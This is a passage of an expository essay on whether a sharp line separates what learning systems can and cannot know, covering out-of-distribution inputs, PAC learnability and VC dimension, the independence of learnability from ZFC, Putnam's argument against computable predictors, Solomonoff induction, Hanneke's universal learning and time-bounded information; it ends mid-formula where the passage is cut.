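# Known and Unknown Domains for Learning Systems: Whether a Sharp Line Can Be Drawn

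## What a learner is, and what "unknown" could mean

A learning system, whether a statistical procedure, a computer program or a person reasoning from experience, turns observations into predictions about things it has not observed. Computer scientists, statisticians and philosophers of knowledge have each described limits on this ability. Some of these limits hold for every possible learner, while others depend on how much computing time a learner has, where its data came from, or which explanations it can consider. Because the same word, "unknown", is used for whatever lies beyond any of these limits, they are easy to mistake for a single limit.

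An engineer trains a program on correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs, then shows it a photograph of an aeroplane. The program answers "cat" or "dog" because those are the only labels it can give. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show that such a program may confidently mislabel the aeroplane. The aeroplane is plainly unknown to the program in some sense, but saying which sense requires a few definitions.

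### Learners, hypotheses and sources

The standard definitions come from statistical learning theory, and *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) sets them out in textbook form. The training data are a finite sequence of pairs, each a photograph x with its label y. A hypothesis is a function h that assigns a label to every possible photograph. A learner is a procedure that takes the training data and returns a hypothesis, which is the finished classifier. The hypothesis class, H, is the set of hypotheses the learner can choose among, and the engineer fixes it before any data arrive. H might contain only the rules that compare a photograph's average brightness with a threshold, or it might contain every function that a neural network of a certain size can compute.

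The photographs have to come from somewhere. Suppose that they come from a camera in an animal shelter. A probability distribution D describes how likely the camera is to produce each possible picture, and the support of D is the region of pictures that it can produce. Aeroplanes lie outside it. If f is the function that gives the correct label, the error of a hypothesis is

L(h) = P(h(x) ≠ f(x)), with x drawn from D.

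A problem is realisable when some hypothesis in H has zero error, meaning the truth is in the class, and misspecified when none does. If the shelter takes in both pale and black cats and both pale and black dogs, every brightness rule makes mistakes, so the class of brightness rules is misspecified. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) describes models as misspecified in many applications.

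Error is defined with respect to D. Since D gives aeroplanes probability zero, a classifier that labels every shelter photograph correctly has error zero even if it calls every aeroplane a dog. "Realisable" therefore describes a hypothesis class together with a source of data, and being realisable for one source guarantees nothing about any other.

Some learners keep several hypotheses instead of settling on one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) describe two ways to do this in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. A learner can keep the version space, which is the set of hypotheses in H that fit all the data so far. Or it can assign a probability to each hypothesis and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The probabilities it assigns before seeing any data are its prior.

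The choice of H or of a prior is an inductive assumption about the world. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, contrasts hard assumptions, which exclude hypotheses from the class, with soft ones, which leave the class large but make the learner prefer some hypotheses to others. A learner with soft assumptions is still assuming something about the world, and according to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), every learning method, including deep neural networks, must have restrictive inductive assumptions.

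### Five things "unknown" can mean

"Unknown" may mean that the learner has not yet observed something, that the data do not determine it, that the learner cannot compute it with its available resources, that a different source produced it, or that no hypothesis in the class can express it.

In the weakest of these senses, an input is unknown if the learner has never seen it. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) defines a known set at each moment, made up of past observations and prior knowledge, and counts an event as novel when it is not in that set. Suppose the shelter camera photographs a tabby tomorrow that the learner has never seen. Pixel by pixel, the photograph is novel, but a good classifier labels it correctly and quickly, and nothing about its source or the cat's species is new. The paper also allows a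 measure of dissimilarity that ignores differences irrelevant to the task. If the measure treats all tabbies alike, the photograph is not novel.

Data can also fail to settle which of two rules is right. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) sorted a public collection of 25,000 cat and dog pictures by colour and built a training set of only bright dogs and dark cats. The rule "dark animals are cats" fits this set perfectly, and so does a rule based on the animal's shape, but the two disagree about a black dog. If each rule starts with a prior probability of one half, Bayesian updating leaves both at one half however many training pictures the learner sees, because both predict every label correctly. The learner can express the right answer and compute what either rule predicts, but it has no reason to prefer one rule.

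Whether more data would help depends on where the data come from. If the shelter photographs a black dog once in a thousand pictures, there is about a 90% chance that the first hundred contain none, but more pictures will eventually include one. If someone has removed the black dogs, as in the experiment, more pictures from the same source will never include one. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves the point with a tiny model. Inputs are either 0 or 1. All training inputs are 0, and their labels are fair coin flips. The label at input 1 equals a hidden bit, itself set by a fair coin flip. The training data don't depend on the hidden bit, so the learner remains exactly one bit uncertain about the label at 1, however many training examples it sees. A single observation at input 1 would remove all of that uncertainty.

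Young also treats a noisy version in which a small share η of the training inputs are 1. In this version, n observations provide essentially no benefit unless η is at least about 1/n. So the claim that something is "not settled by the data" is incomplete unless it specifies how much data there is and where it comes from.

Computation is a separate obstacle. Suppose one shelter photograph came out too dark to show the animal, but its file includes a paragraph describing the animal, encrypted with a standard cipher and a 128-bit key. For practical purposes, only one key turns the scrambled text into sensible English, so the file determines the label. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and no known shortcut is much faster. A learner with unlimited time would find the key and read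 the description. For a bounded observer, one with a fixed limit on its computing time, the label is effectively hidden, even though no further photograph is needed to determine it.

A different source is not necessarily harder for the classifier. If a cattery sends in photographs of cats that could just as well have come from the shelter, every photograph lies in the support of D and the classifier gets them all right. The source is still different because the cattery sends no dogs, but this shows only in the proportions of cats and dogs, not in any single picture. Pictures can also leave the support and keep their label, as when someone replaces photographs of cats with cartoons of cats. Li and colleagues call such label-preserving changes covariate shifts, and they call the arrival of a new class, such as aeroplanes, a semantic shift. A strange input can also occur when the equipment is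 working properly. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski et al., 2021) describes a bird shown to a cat and dog network as a valid sample from a different world.

Finally, the truth may not be among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose a shelter photograph shows a cat and a dog side by side. It comes from the usual source and may even have been in the training data, but the right answer is "both", which no function from photographs to the two labels can return. Prijatelj and colleagues call a statement undetermined if it has not yet been established as true or false but still can be, and undefined if no description gives it a meaning. For the learner with two rules, "this black dog is a cat" is undetermined, while "this is an aeroplane" is undefined because the learner's language has no such label. The engineer could add a label "neither", a small version of what philosophers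 call a catch-all hypothesis, but the learner would still need to find out what the pictures under that label look like.

The aeroplane is a vivid example of the unknown, but it does not define the term well because it is unobserved, from another source and inexpressible all at once. Each of these properties can occur without the others.

### Uncertain is not unknown

Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) write in *Learning and the Unknown* that "uncertain is not unknown", and that a learner may show no sign of doubt about an input that is unknown to it.

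The arithmetic inside an ordinary classifier shows why. The network computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With two labels,

P(cat) = e^a / (e^a + e^b),

where a is the score for "cat" and b the score for "dog". Only the difference between the scores matters. A familiar shelter photograph, taken at dusk, might get 2.1 for cat and 2.0 for dog, which makes 52% against 48%: the classifier is torn, over a picture of exactly the kind it was built for. The aeroplane might get −6 for cat and −2 for dog. Both scores are low, but they differ by 4, and the classifier reports "dog" with 98% probability. It has answered the question "if this is a cat or a dog, which?", and an aeroplane can have features that tip that balance heavily. The effect is old news in the field. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and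 Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got a predicted class probability of 91%.

A learner that also tracked its uncertainty about the hypotheses themselves could still miss the aeroplane. Li and colleagues argue that as cat and dog photographs accumulate without limit, such a learner's uncertainty about which hypothesis in its class is best shrinks towards zero, even though it could still be shown an aeroplane. Uncertainty among the hypotheses in a class is a different quantity from the chance that an input came from elsewhere, and detection methods that use one as a stand-in for the other often fail.

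### Three tests for a sharp line

Any of the five senses of "unknown" might supply a line between what a learner can and cannot know. For the line to be sharp, there must be a fact about which side each case falls on. The support of the shelter's distribution meets this requirement, at least in theory, because the camera either can or cannot produce a given picture. "Looks unfamiliar" does not meet it, because resemblance has no clear boundary. Researchers call inputs from other sources "near" when they resemble the training data in some way, which leaves open how much resemblance is enough.

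A sharp line must also stay in the same place when the learner or the description changes, and many proposed lines do not. A black dog is a settled case for a learner whose only hypothesis is "dark animals are cats", but not for one that also considers shape. The division between irreducible noise and lack of knowledge also shifts with the model. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a richer model can in principle explain as structure what a simpler model treats as irreducible noise.

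Even with a fixed source, the line can move when the data are described differently. Suppose the brightness b of the shelter's pictures is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1 throughout that range. A learner that flags pictures with density below 0.8 as unusual will flag none of them. If the camera instead records the square of the brightness, the density becomes 1/(2b), which is 5 for a dark picture with b = 0.1 and about 0.56 for a bright one with b = 0.9. The learner now flags the bright picture, although neither the picture nor the shelter has changed. Li and colleagues point out that the ratio between the densities of two sources does not depend on the description, but computing it requires knowing the other source.

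The remaining demand is that the learner itself can recognise which side of the line it is on. This does not follow from the other two, because the definitions refer to things the learner never sees. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe the learner as blind to both the distribution and the labelling function; it has only the training data. In their example, half of an island's papayas are tasty, and a classifier memorises every papaya tasted so far and calls all others "not tasty". It makes no mistakes on the training data, but its true error is one half. The true error is a definite number, the same for anyone who knows the island's papayas, but the learner can compute only its training error, which is zero.

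Recognition can also be possible on one side only. A single image of an aeroplane would refute the claim that the shelter camera will never send anything but cats and dogs, but no finite number of cat and dog images could confirm it. Prijatelj and colleagues prove a corresponding result for a program that compares two endless strings of symbols. It can tell that they differ as soon as it finds a mismatch, but it never halts if they are equal.

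Recognisability also does not guarantee the other properties. "Flag every picture whose top probability is below 60%" is a definite rule that any classifier can apply to itself. But a second classifier, trained on the same photographs from a different random start, may flag different pictures. If a line passes the other two tests but the learner cannot recognise it, the line still limits what the learner gets right, and it cannot prompt the learner to ask for help or withhold an answer.

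## Limits that hold for every learner

Learning theory has one definite line that does not depend on the choice of learner. It divides hypothesis classes into those that some learner can master from a fixed number of examples and those that no learner can. The line classifies whole classes, so it does not determine whether a single input, such as the aeroplane, is knowable. It also depends on a demanding definition of success.

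### Classes that a learner can learn

That definition is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, credits to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. A hypothesis class H is PAC learnable if there are a learner and a function m(ε, δ) that satisfy this condition for all ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution D and every true labelling f in H: if the learner receives at least m(ε, δ) independent labelled examples from D, then with probability at least 1 − δ it returns a hypothesis whose error is at most ε. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. The number of examples may depend on H, ε and δ, but not on D or f. An engineer can therefore decide how many photographs to collect without knowing anything about the shelter, provided that H contains the true labelling.

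Suppose the true rule has the form "cat if the average brightness is at least t, otherwise dog". A simple learner sets its threshold at the brightness of the darkest cat in its training pictures, so it errs only on cats darker than that one. Its error can exceed ε only if all n training pictures miss the strip of brightness just above the true threshold that contains a share ε of the shelter's pictures. This has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 4.8% for ε = 0.05 and n = 59. So 59 photographs are enough for 95% accuracy with 95% confidence, wherever the true threshold lies and however brightness is distributed across the shelter's pictures.

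This class is easy because it can produce so few patterns of labels. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, it contains a rule that gives those labels. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. The brightness rules shatter any single picture, since one threshold labels it a cat and another labels it a dog. They shatter no pair, because no threshold labels the darker picture a cat and the brighter one a dog. For pictures of brightness 0.3 and 0.7, they can produce dog and dog, dog and cat, or cat and cat, but not cat and dog. The class therefore has VC dimension 1, although it contains infinitely many rules. Rules of the form "cat if the brightness lies between s and t" have VC dimension 2, because no such rule can label the outer two of three pictures cats and the middle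 one a dog. If there are infinitely many possible pictures, the class of all labellings has infinite VC dimension.

The central theorem is that a class of yes/no rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017) recall in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* that a class of dimension d requires (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, up to a constant factor. If no rule in the class is always correct, the learner can aim only to come within ε of the best rule's error, and the number of examples needed then typically grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The theorem covers every learner, including ones that no computer could run. It concerns only the number of examples, and the computing time can be prohibitive even when there are enough of them.

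### No free lunch

No learner can succeed when the VC dimension is infinite, and the reason, known as the no-free-lunch argument, can be illustrated with four pictures. A learner sees the labels of two pictures and has to predict the labels of the other two, which have four possible labellings: cat-cat, cat-dog, dog-cat and dog-dog. If it predicts cat-dog, it makes one, zero, two and one mistakes respectively, an average of one mistake in two pictures. Any other prediction gives the same numbers in a different order. With k unseen pictures there are 2ᵏ possible labellings, and each picture is a cat in exactly half of them, so every learner gets half the unseen pictures wrong when averaged over all labellings.

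No number of examples is enough to PAC-learn a class with infinite VC dimension. For any n, the class shatters some set of 2n pictures. Suppose the camera produces each of these with equal probability. A learner given n examples sees at most half of the pictures, and on the rest it errs half the time, averaged over all labellings, so its average error is at least 1/4. For some labelling, its expected error must therefore be at least 1/4, which means that its error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Since the class shatters the set, it contains a rule that gives this labelling, so the learner fails even though the problem is realisable.

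Averaging over all labellings describes a world in which the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the rest. The argument works even if the real world is not like this, because it requires only one bad labelling for each learner. Which labelling is bad depends on the learner. A learner that always answers "cat" fails completely in a world of dogs but is perfect in a world of cats. Although the limit applies to every learner, it puts no particular fact out of reach of all of them, because for any labelling there is a learner that happens to guess it.

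The engineer can usually work out a class's VC dimension before any data arrive, so in that sense people can recognise which side of the line a class is on. But the guarantee assumes that the truth is in the class, and the learner cannot confirm this from its training data. Even if the truth is in the class, the learner with 59 photographs cannot tell whether its sample was one of the unlucky 5%.

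### Where the axioms of mathematics leave the answer open

Not every learning problem has something like a VC dimension, as Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues showed in work whose journal version appeared in 2019. Their counterexample is a problem called estimating the maximum, or EMX. The learner sees numbers between 0 and 1, drawn independently from an unknown distribution that puts all its probability on a finite or infinite list of numbers. It must name a finite set that will contain nearly as many future draws as any finite set could. For each distribution, some finite set contains 99% of future draws, but the learner needs one sample size that works for every distribution.

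Ben-David and colleagues recast this as a game in which two players cooperate. Alice receives a finite set S of points and sends a few of them to Bob, who must reply with a finite set that contains all of S. If the points are whole numbers, Alice sends only the largest, and Bob replies with every whole number up to it. The question is whether some fixed number of points is enough, however large S is.

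A good strategy for the game yields a good learner. Suppose two points are always enough for Alice's summary. Given m draws, the learner collects Bob's replies to every choice of one or two of them and outputs their union. Now add one more draw, which the learner's set should contain. Alice could summarise all m + 1 draws with two of them, and Bob's reply to those two would contain all the others. The learner can therefore miss the last draw only if it is one of those two, which has probability at most 2/(m + 1) because the draws are equally likely to come in any order. With 59 draws, this bound is one in thirty. Conversely, for this problem, if a learner exists, so does a strategy that uses a fixed number of points.

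Whether such a strategy exists depends on how many numbers there are between 0 and 1. Mathematicians write ℵ₀ for the size of the set of whole numbers, ℵ₁ for the next larger infinite size, and so on. Alice and Bob can order a set of size ℵ₁ so that each point has only countably many predecessors, which they number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Alice then sends the last point of S in this order. The remaining points of S are among its predecessors, so she also sends the one with the highest number, and Bob replies with the last point and every predecessor up to that number. Each next larger infinite size requires one more point, so k + 1 points suffice exactly when the set has size at most ℵₖ. The learner therefore exists if and only if the set of numbers between 0 and 1 has size ℵ₁, ℵ₂ or any other ℵₖ with finite k.

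The standard axioms of mathematics, ZFC, do not settle which of these sizes is correct. They are compatible with ℵ₁ (the continuum hypothesis) and also with sizes beyond every ℵₖ. If the axioms are consistent, nobody can prove from them either that EMX is learnable for finite sets of real numbers or that it is not. The journal version calls this "undecidable". Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, prefers "independent" and keeps "undecidable" for questions that no computer program can answer in finite time. The EMX result concerns whether any learning rule exists, computable or not.

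Two inputs and four rules are enough to show that a class has VC dimension at least 2, and the other dimensions in common use have similar finite demonstrations. Ben-David and colleagues show that no dimension of this kind can characterise EMX, which is a stronger result than independence alone. They compare two mathematical universes that satisfy the axioms and contain the same real numbers and the same finite sets of them. Any dimension that admits finite demonstrations has the same value in both, yet EMX is learnable in only one. Because the general EMX problem includes classification, regression and some forms of clustering, no such dimension exists for learning in general.

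Ben-David and colleagues concede that their case may not arise in practice. A digital camera, for example, produces finite files, of which there are only countably many, and on a countable set Alice never needs more than one point. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) discusses a claim that such independence cannot occur once learners have to be computable. The independence result shows that the definition of learnability is less definite than it looks when it covers arbitrary sets and arbitrary rules.

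Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, found the same effect in a different problem, learning a class of VC dimension two from positive examples alone. Medical records provide data of this kind when they list confirmed cases of a disease without certifying that anyone else is free of it. The learner must answer with a hypothesis from the class, and each hypothesis is either a single point or a huge set A together with one extra point, its marker. A learner that sees many different points of A, and no marker, can infer that the true hypothesis includes all of A but cannot tell which marker goes with it. If it picks a marker at random from a long list, it will seldom pick a harmful one, and it provably succeeds. A deterministic learner has to vary its choice with the sample, and whether it can do so well enough depends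 on the size of A and, at certain sizes, on the axioms of set theory. On every countable domain, three combinatorial conditions determine which classes such a learner can learn.

### Predicting a sequence

The PAC definition takes a hypothesis class as given, and one might hope to escape its limits with a class so broad that it excludes nothing realistic. The best-developed attempt concerns a learner that watches a sequence of zeros and ones and, at each step, gives a probability for the next bit. Many other problems can take this form once one encodes the observations as bits. The broad class consists of all computable measures. A measure μ assigns a probability μ(x) to every finite string x, such that μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x), and it is computable if some program calculates these probabilities. There are only countably many programs, so one can number the computable measures μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and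 so on, give each a positive weight w(i) with the weights adding up to at most one, and form the Bayesian mixture

ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + w(3)μ₃(x) + …

The mixture assigns probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x) to a 1 after x. If a computable measure μ generates the sequence, the mixture's predictions converge to those of μ with probability one. A deterministic pattern such as 010101… is the special case in which μ gives one sequence all the probability.

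A bound on the mixture's losses holds for every sequence, whatever generated it. Let the loss of a prediction be −log₂ of the probability given to the bit that occurs, so that a certain and correct prediction costs nothing and a fifty-fifty prediction costs one bit. Added up over a string x, a predictor's losses come to −log₂ of the probability it gives to x as a whole. Since ξ(x) is a sum that includes the term w(i)μᵢ(x), it is at least as large as that term, and therefore

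loss of ξ on x ≤ loss of μᵢ on x − log₂ w(i).

The mixture's regret relative to μᵢ, meaning its extra loss, is at most −log₂ w(i) for a sequence of any length. For example, a mixture might give weight 1/4 to "always 1" and weight 3/4 to a fair coin. On an unbroken run of ones, the fair coin loses one bit at every step, while the mixture loses less than two bits in total. After ten ones, the mixture gives the next 1 a probability of 99.85%.

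The bound suggests a modest kind of universality. Nature may not be computable, so the mixture may fail on some sequences. But the predictors that people can build are presumably computable, and the mixture does nearly as well as each of them on every sequence. The 2026 chapter *Solomonoff induction* compares this with an idea of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that no method of induction is sure to succeed and sought one that succeeds whenever any method does. However, the mixture over all computable measures is not itself computable, so people cannot build it.

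### Putnam's diagonal argument

This defect has no repair. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument, directed against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a logic of induction, from which it follows that no computable predictor converges on every computable sequence. The proof takes a few lines. Let p be any computable predictor. Build a sequence one bit at a time: run p on the bits so far, and append a bit to which p gives a probability of at most one half. There always is one, because the two probabilities add up to one. These instructions amount to a program, so the sequence is computable. Yet p never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so its predictions cannot converge to the truth. (If p yields only approximate probabilities, one can append a bit whose probability is certain to be below 0.6, and the argument still works.)

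Laplace's rule of succession illustrates the construction. If k of the first n bits are 1s, the rule gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is a 1. If ties go to 0, the sequence begins as follows.

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit appended | Probability the rule gave that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 2/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
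| 0101 | 3/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 |

Laplace's rule can never learn the sequence 010101…, which a child could continue. The rule looks only at how many ones have occurred and ignores their order. After an even number of bits, the zeros and ones are tied. After an odd number, there is one more zero than ones, so the rule makes a 1 look less likely, although a 1 always comes next. This repeats forever. Ignoring order is a sensible inductive assumption for tosses of a bent coin, but it rules out alternation from the start.

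On 0101…, the rule's average loss per bit also settles at one bit. This is the same average loss it would have on tosses of a fair coin, where a probability of one half is the best possible prediction. A learner that keeps only its total loss therefore can't tell a perfectly regular sequence from a perfectly random one.

A different predictor whose hypotheses include alternation learns 0101… within a few steps, but the construction yields another sequence that defeats it. As with no free lunch, every computable predictor has some computable sequence that it never learns, but no computable sequence defeats every computable predictor, because a program that prints the sequence can also predict it. Each predictor therefore has a definite line between what it learns and what it misses, and that line varies from one predictor to another.

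### Solomonoff and Levin's way round

Ray Solomonoff, in 1964, and Leonid Levin, who made the idea rigorous a few years later, tried to avoid the argument by widening the class. No program can list exactly the computable measures, because no program can tell in general which other programs will always finish. But it is easy to list all programs, including those that don't always finish, so Solomonoff and Levin included them all in their mixture.

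One can picture the result as a universal machine U, a computer able to imitate any other, that reads the tosses of a fair coin as its program. The Solomonoff prior of a string b is, in effect, the probability that the output begins with b:

λ_U(b) = sum of 2^(−length of ρ),

where ρ runs over the minimal programs that make U print b, meaning that no shorter beginning of ρ would do. A program of ten bits contributes 1/1024 and a program of twenty bits about a millionth, so strings with short descriptions get more probability. Some programs print b and then run on forever without printing another bit. Because of them, λ_U(b) can be larger than λ_U(b0) + λ_U(b1), and the prior is only a "semi-measure", a probability measure with leaks.

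We can approximate λ_U(b) by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each program's contribution when it prints b. The total rises towards the true value, but we never know how far it still is from that value. Mathematicians call such quantities semi-computable. The class of semi-computable semi-measures contains universal members, which dominate every member up to a constant factor, and Putnam's argument does not apply to this class.

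The problem returns when one asks for a prediction. The probability of a 1 after b is the ratio λ_U(b1)/λ_U(b), and while the approximations to the numerator and denominator both rise, their ratio can move up and down. It reaches the right value in the limit, but a later approximation may be worse than an earlier one. Anyone using the method must stop at some point and act on the current estimate. As *Solomonoff induction* points out, if a computable procedure decides when to stop, the method is computable, and it fails on some computable sequence. If no computable procedure decides, nobody can carry out the method. Allowing every predictor that is computable in the limit does not help either, because the same diagonal construction works one level up.

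The other weakness is that the predictions depend on the choice of U. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, asks what such a predictor would output after ten zeros. On an ordinary machine, the program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by ones, but on a contrived machine it is longer. So some Solomonoff predictors predict another zero and others predict a one, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either machine.

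Defenders have an answer to each complaint. Any universal machine can run another's programs with the help of a translating program of fixed length, so two Solomonoff priors differ by at most a constant factor in either direction, and their predictions therefore almost surely converge. To address computability, one can limit the time spent searching for programs and raise the limit as resources allow.

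Neth argues that the two answers undermine each other because one can have convergence or computability, but not both. A usable approximation is a computable probability measure, so by Putnam's construction it gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different approximations may rule out different sequences. Convergence depended on the priors agreeing about what has probability zero. When they disagree, shared evidence can move them further apart. In an extreme case, one learner treats every bit as a fair coin toss and another is certain that every bit will be 0. If 0s keep coming, the first will always put the probability that the next bit is 1 at one half, and the second will always put it at zero.

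A defender might reply that the true probabilities are those of the Solomonoff prior and that the approximations are only tools for reporting them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold an incomputable prior in any meaningful sense, since its behavior will always correspond to something computable. But he leaves open what makes an agent have one prior rather than another.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, claim that Solomonoff has arguably solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. They compare his prior's role in induction to set theory's role in deduction, and treat it as a gold standard for practical methods to approach, which can be worth having even if no method reaches it. But *Solomonoff induction* points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to the ideal under some choice of universal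 machine and time limit, and this objection seems hard to answer. The advice to approximate the ideal then rules out no computable predictor unless one also argues for a particular machine, which amounts to defending an inductive assumption. The choice of machine can matter a good deal. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that an unlucky prior can make agents that act on their predictions misbehave drastically.

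A line between computable and incomputable sources remains. In the long run it does not depend on the choice of machine, but only a learner that nobody can run can learn every computable source.

### Learning whenever learning is possible

In both PAC learning and sequence prediction, what can be learned depends on what counts as success. The class of all labellings of the whole numbers as cats and dogs has infinite VC dimension, so it is not PAC learnable. Yet suppose that the numbers arrive independently from a fixed distribution, and that a learner memorises every label it sees and answers "dog" for any number it has not met. The probability that the next number is new shrinks towards zero, and so does the learner's error, for every distribution and every labelling. Theorists call such a learner universally consistent, but the number of examples it needs to reach a given accuracy cannot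 be known in advance.

Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, studies when learning is possible if the inputs need not be independent or come from a fixed distribution. A process produces inputs X₁, X₂, X₃, …, and a fixed but unknown function labels them. A learning rule is universally consistent for the process if its long-run average loss tends to zero for every labelling function. For some processes, no rule can achieve this. For example, if the inputs are 1, 2, 3, …, every input is new and the earlier labels may carry no information about the later ones, so the no-free-lunch argument applies at every step.

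The answer depends on what the learner may observe after training. Hanneke distinguishes inductive learning, where the predictor is fixed after training; self-adaptive learning, where the learner keeps seeing inputs without labels; and online learning, where it receives the correct label after each prediction. Suppose the process shows 1 twice, 2 four times, 3 eight times and so on. An online learner errs at most once per number, so its average loss approaches zero. An inductive or self-adaptive learner gets no labels for numbers that first appear after training, and these eventually make up almost the whole sequence.

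Hanneke proves that universal learning is possible for the same processes in the inductive and self-adaptive settings, and he characterises them by a condition on long-run frequencies. Roughly, if a series of regions shrinks to nothing, the long-run share of inputs that fall in them must shrink to zero. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … violates this condition because the regions of numbers above n shrink to nothing as n grows, yet each contains all but finitely many of the inputs. Universal online learning is possible for strictly more processes.

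His most striking result is that in the self-adaptive setting a single rule is universally consistent for every process for which any rule is. Hanneke calls such a rule optimistically universal. Its user assumes only that the task is possible, because if the rule fails, no other self-adaptive rule could have been universally consistent for that process. Reichenbach wanted this kind of guarantee, and Putnam's argument rules it out for computable predictors. The two results are compatible because Hanneke's rules need not be computable and they predict labels, not inputs. In the inductive setting no optimistically universal rule exists, although each learnable process has a rule that works for it. Hanneke's paper left the online case unsettled.

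This line has the best claim so far to being independent of the learner. A process either satisfies the condition or does not, and in the self-adaptive setting a single rule can learn from every process that satisfies it, so there is no need to choose between learners that fail on different processes. The line still depends on what the learner may observe and on the requirement that the learner succeed with every labelling function. Under that requirement, the process 1, 2, 3, … counts as unlearnable, even though a learner that assumes even numbers are labelled "cat" would do perfectly on it if that were true.

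Hanneke argues that no statistical test can reliably detect, even with unlimited data, whether a process permits universal learning, and a construction in Putnam's style shows why. A reliable test must eventually output "not learnable" if every number from some point on is new, and "learnable" if a single old number repeats forever from some point on. The construction therefore supplies new numbers until the test outputs "not learnable", then repeats an old number until it outputs "learnable", and keeps alternating. The resulting process is either learnable or not, but the test changes its output infinitely often and never settles on the correct one. A learner that relies on Hanneke's rule has to assume that learning is possible, because no amount of observation can establish it.

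## Information that bounded computation cannot extract

Many of these general limits concern learners with unlimited time to compute. An observer with bounded computation may also be unable to extract information that is present in the data, as with the encrypted description in the shelter's file. Measuring how much of a sample is out of reach for such an observer requires a notion of information that accounts for limits on computation, which the two classical measures leave out.

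### Two measures that ignore the cost of computing

Shannon entropy, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, measures how unpredictable a source is. If a random variable X takes the value x with probability P(x), its entropy is

H(X) = E[log 1/P(X)],

where E is the average over the values of X and the logarithm has base 2. No code can communicate the values of X in fewer bits than this on average. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. A source that picks one of 2²⁵⁶ equally likely strings has an entropy of 256 bits, however long the strings are.

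Unlike entropy, which is a property of a source, Kolmogorov complexity is a property of a single string. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Switching to another programming language changes it by at most a constant that does not depend on x. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

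Neither definition limits computing time. A code that achieves Shannon's limit may take centuries to decode, and the shortest program for a string may run for longer than the age of the universe. Both measures therefore describe what the data contain for an observer with unlimited computing power.

### A million bits from a 256-bit seed

A pseudorandom generator makes the difference plain. It is a program G that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed length k. For every efficient test D, which answers 0 or 1, the generator must satisfy

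|P(D(G(s)) = 1) − P(D(u) = 1)| ≤ ε(k),

where s is a random seed, u is a truly random string as long as G(s), and ε(k), the test's advantage, shrinks faster than 1/kᶜ for every c. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, recall an equivalent condition that the computer scientist Andrew Yao gave in 1982: no efficient program that has seen the bits so far can guess the next one noticeably better than by tossing a coin.

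Suppose a learner sees a million bits that such a generator produced from a 256-bit seed. There are only 2²⁵⁶ seeds, so the string's entropy is at most 256 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 256 bits plus the length of G. A learner with unlimited time could run G on every seed and discard those whose output does not match the bits seen so far. If wrong seeds match those bits no more often than coin tosses would, the chance that any wrong seed survives 300 bits is about one in 17 trillion. The learner would then predict the remaining 999,700 bits without a mistake. An efficient learner without the seed does hardly better on the last bit than on the first. More data cannot help, because the first 300 bits already determine the rest.

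The definition describes how difficulty grows with the seed length k, so it does not strictly apply to a single length. For a 256-bit seed, the claim has to be about the number of steps needed. Trying every seed would take about 10⁷⁷ runs of G, and nobody knows a much quicker method for well-designed generators.

Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient program can find an input that gives a specified output, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product. No one has proved that any function is one-way, but much everyday software relies on the assumption that some are. For example, JAX, a numerical computing library, produces its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

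### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues put a time limit into the definition of information. They consider programs P that define a probability distribution over strings of n bits. Such a program must be able to calculate the probability of any given string and to draw a random string from the distribution, each within T(n) steps. For a random variable X, let P* be the program of this kind that minimises

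|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

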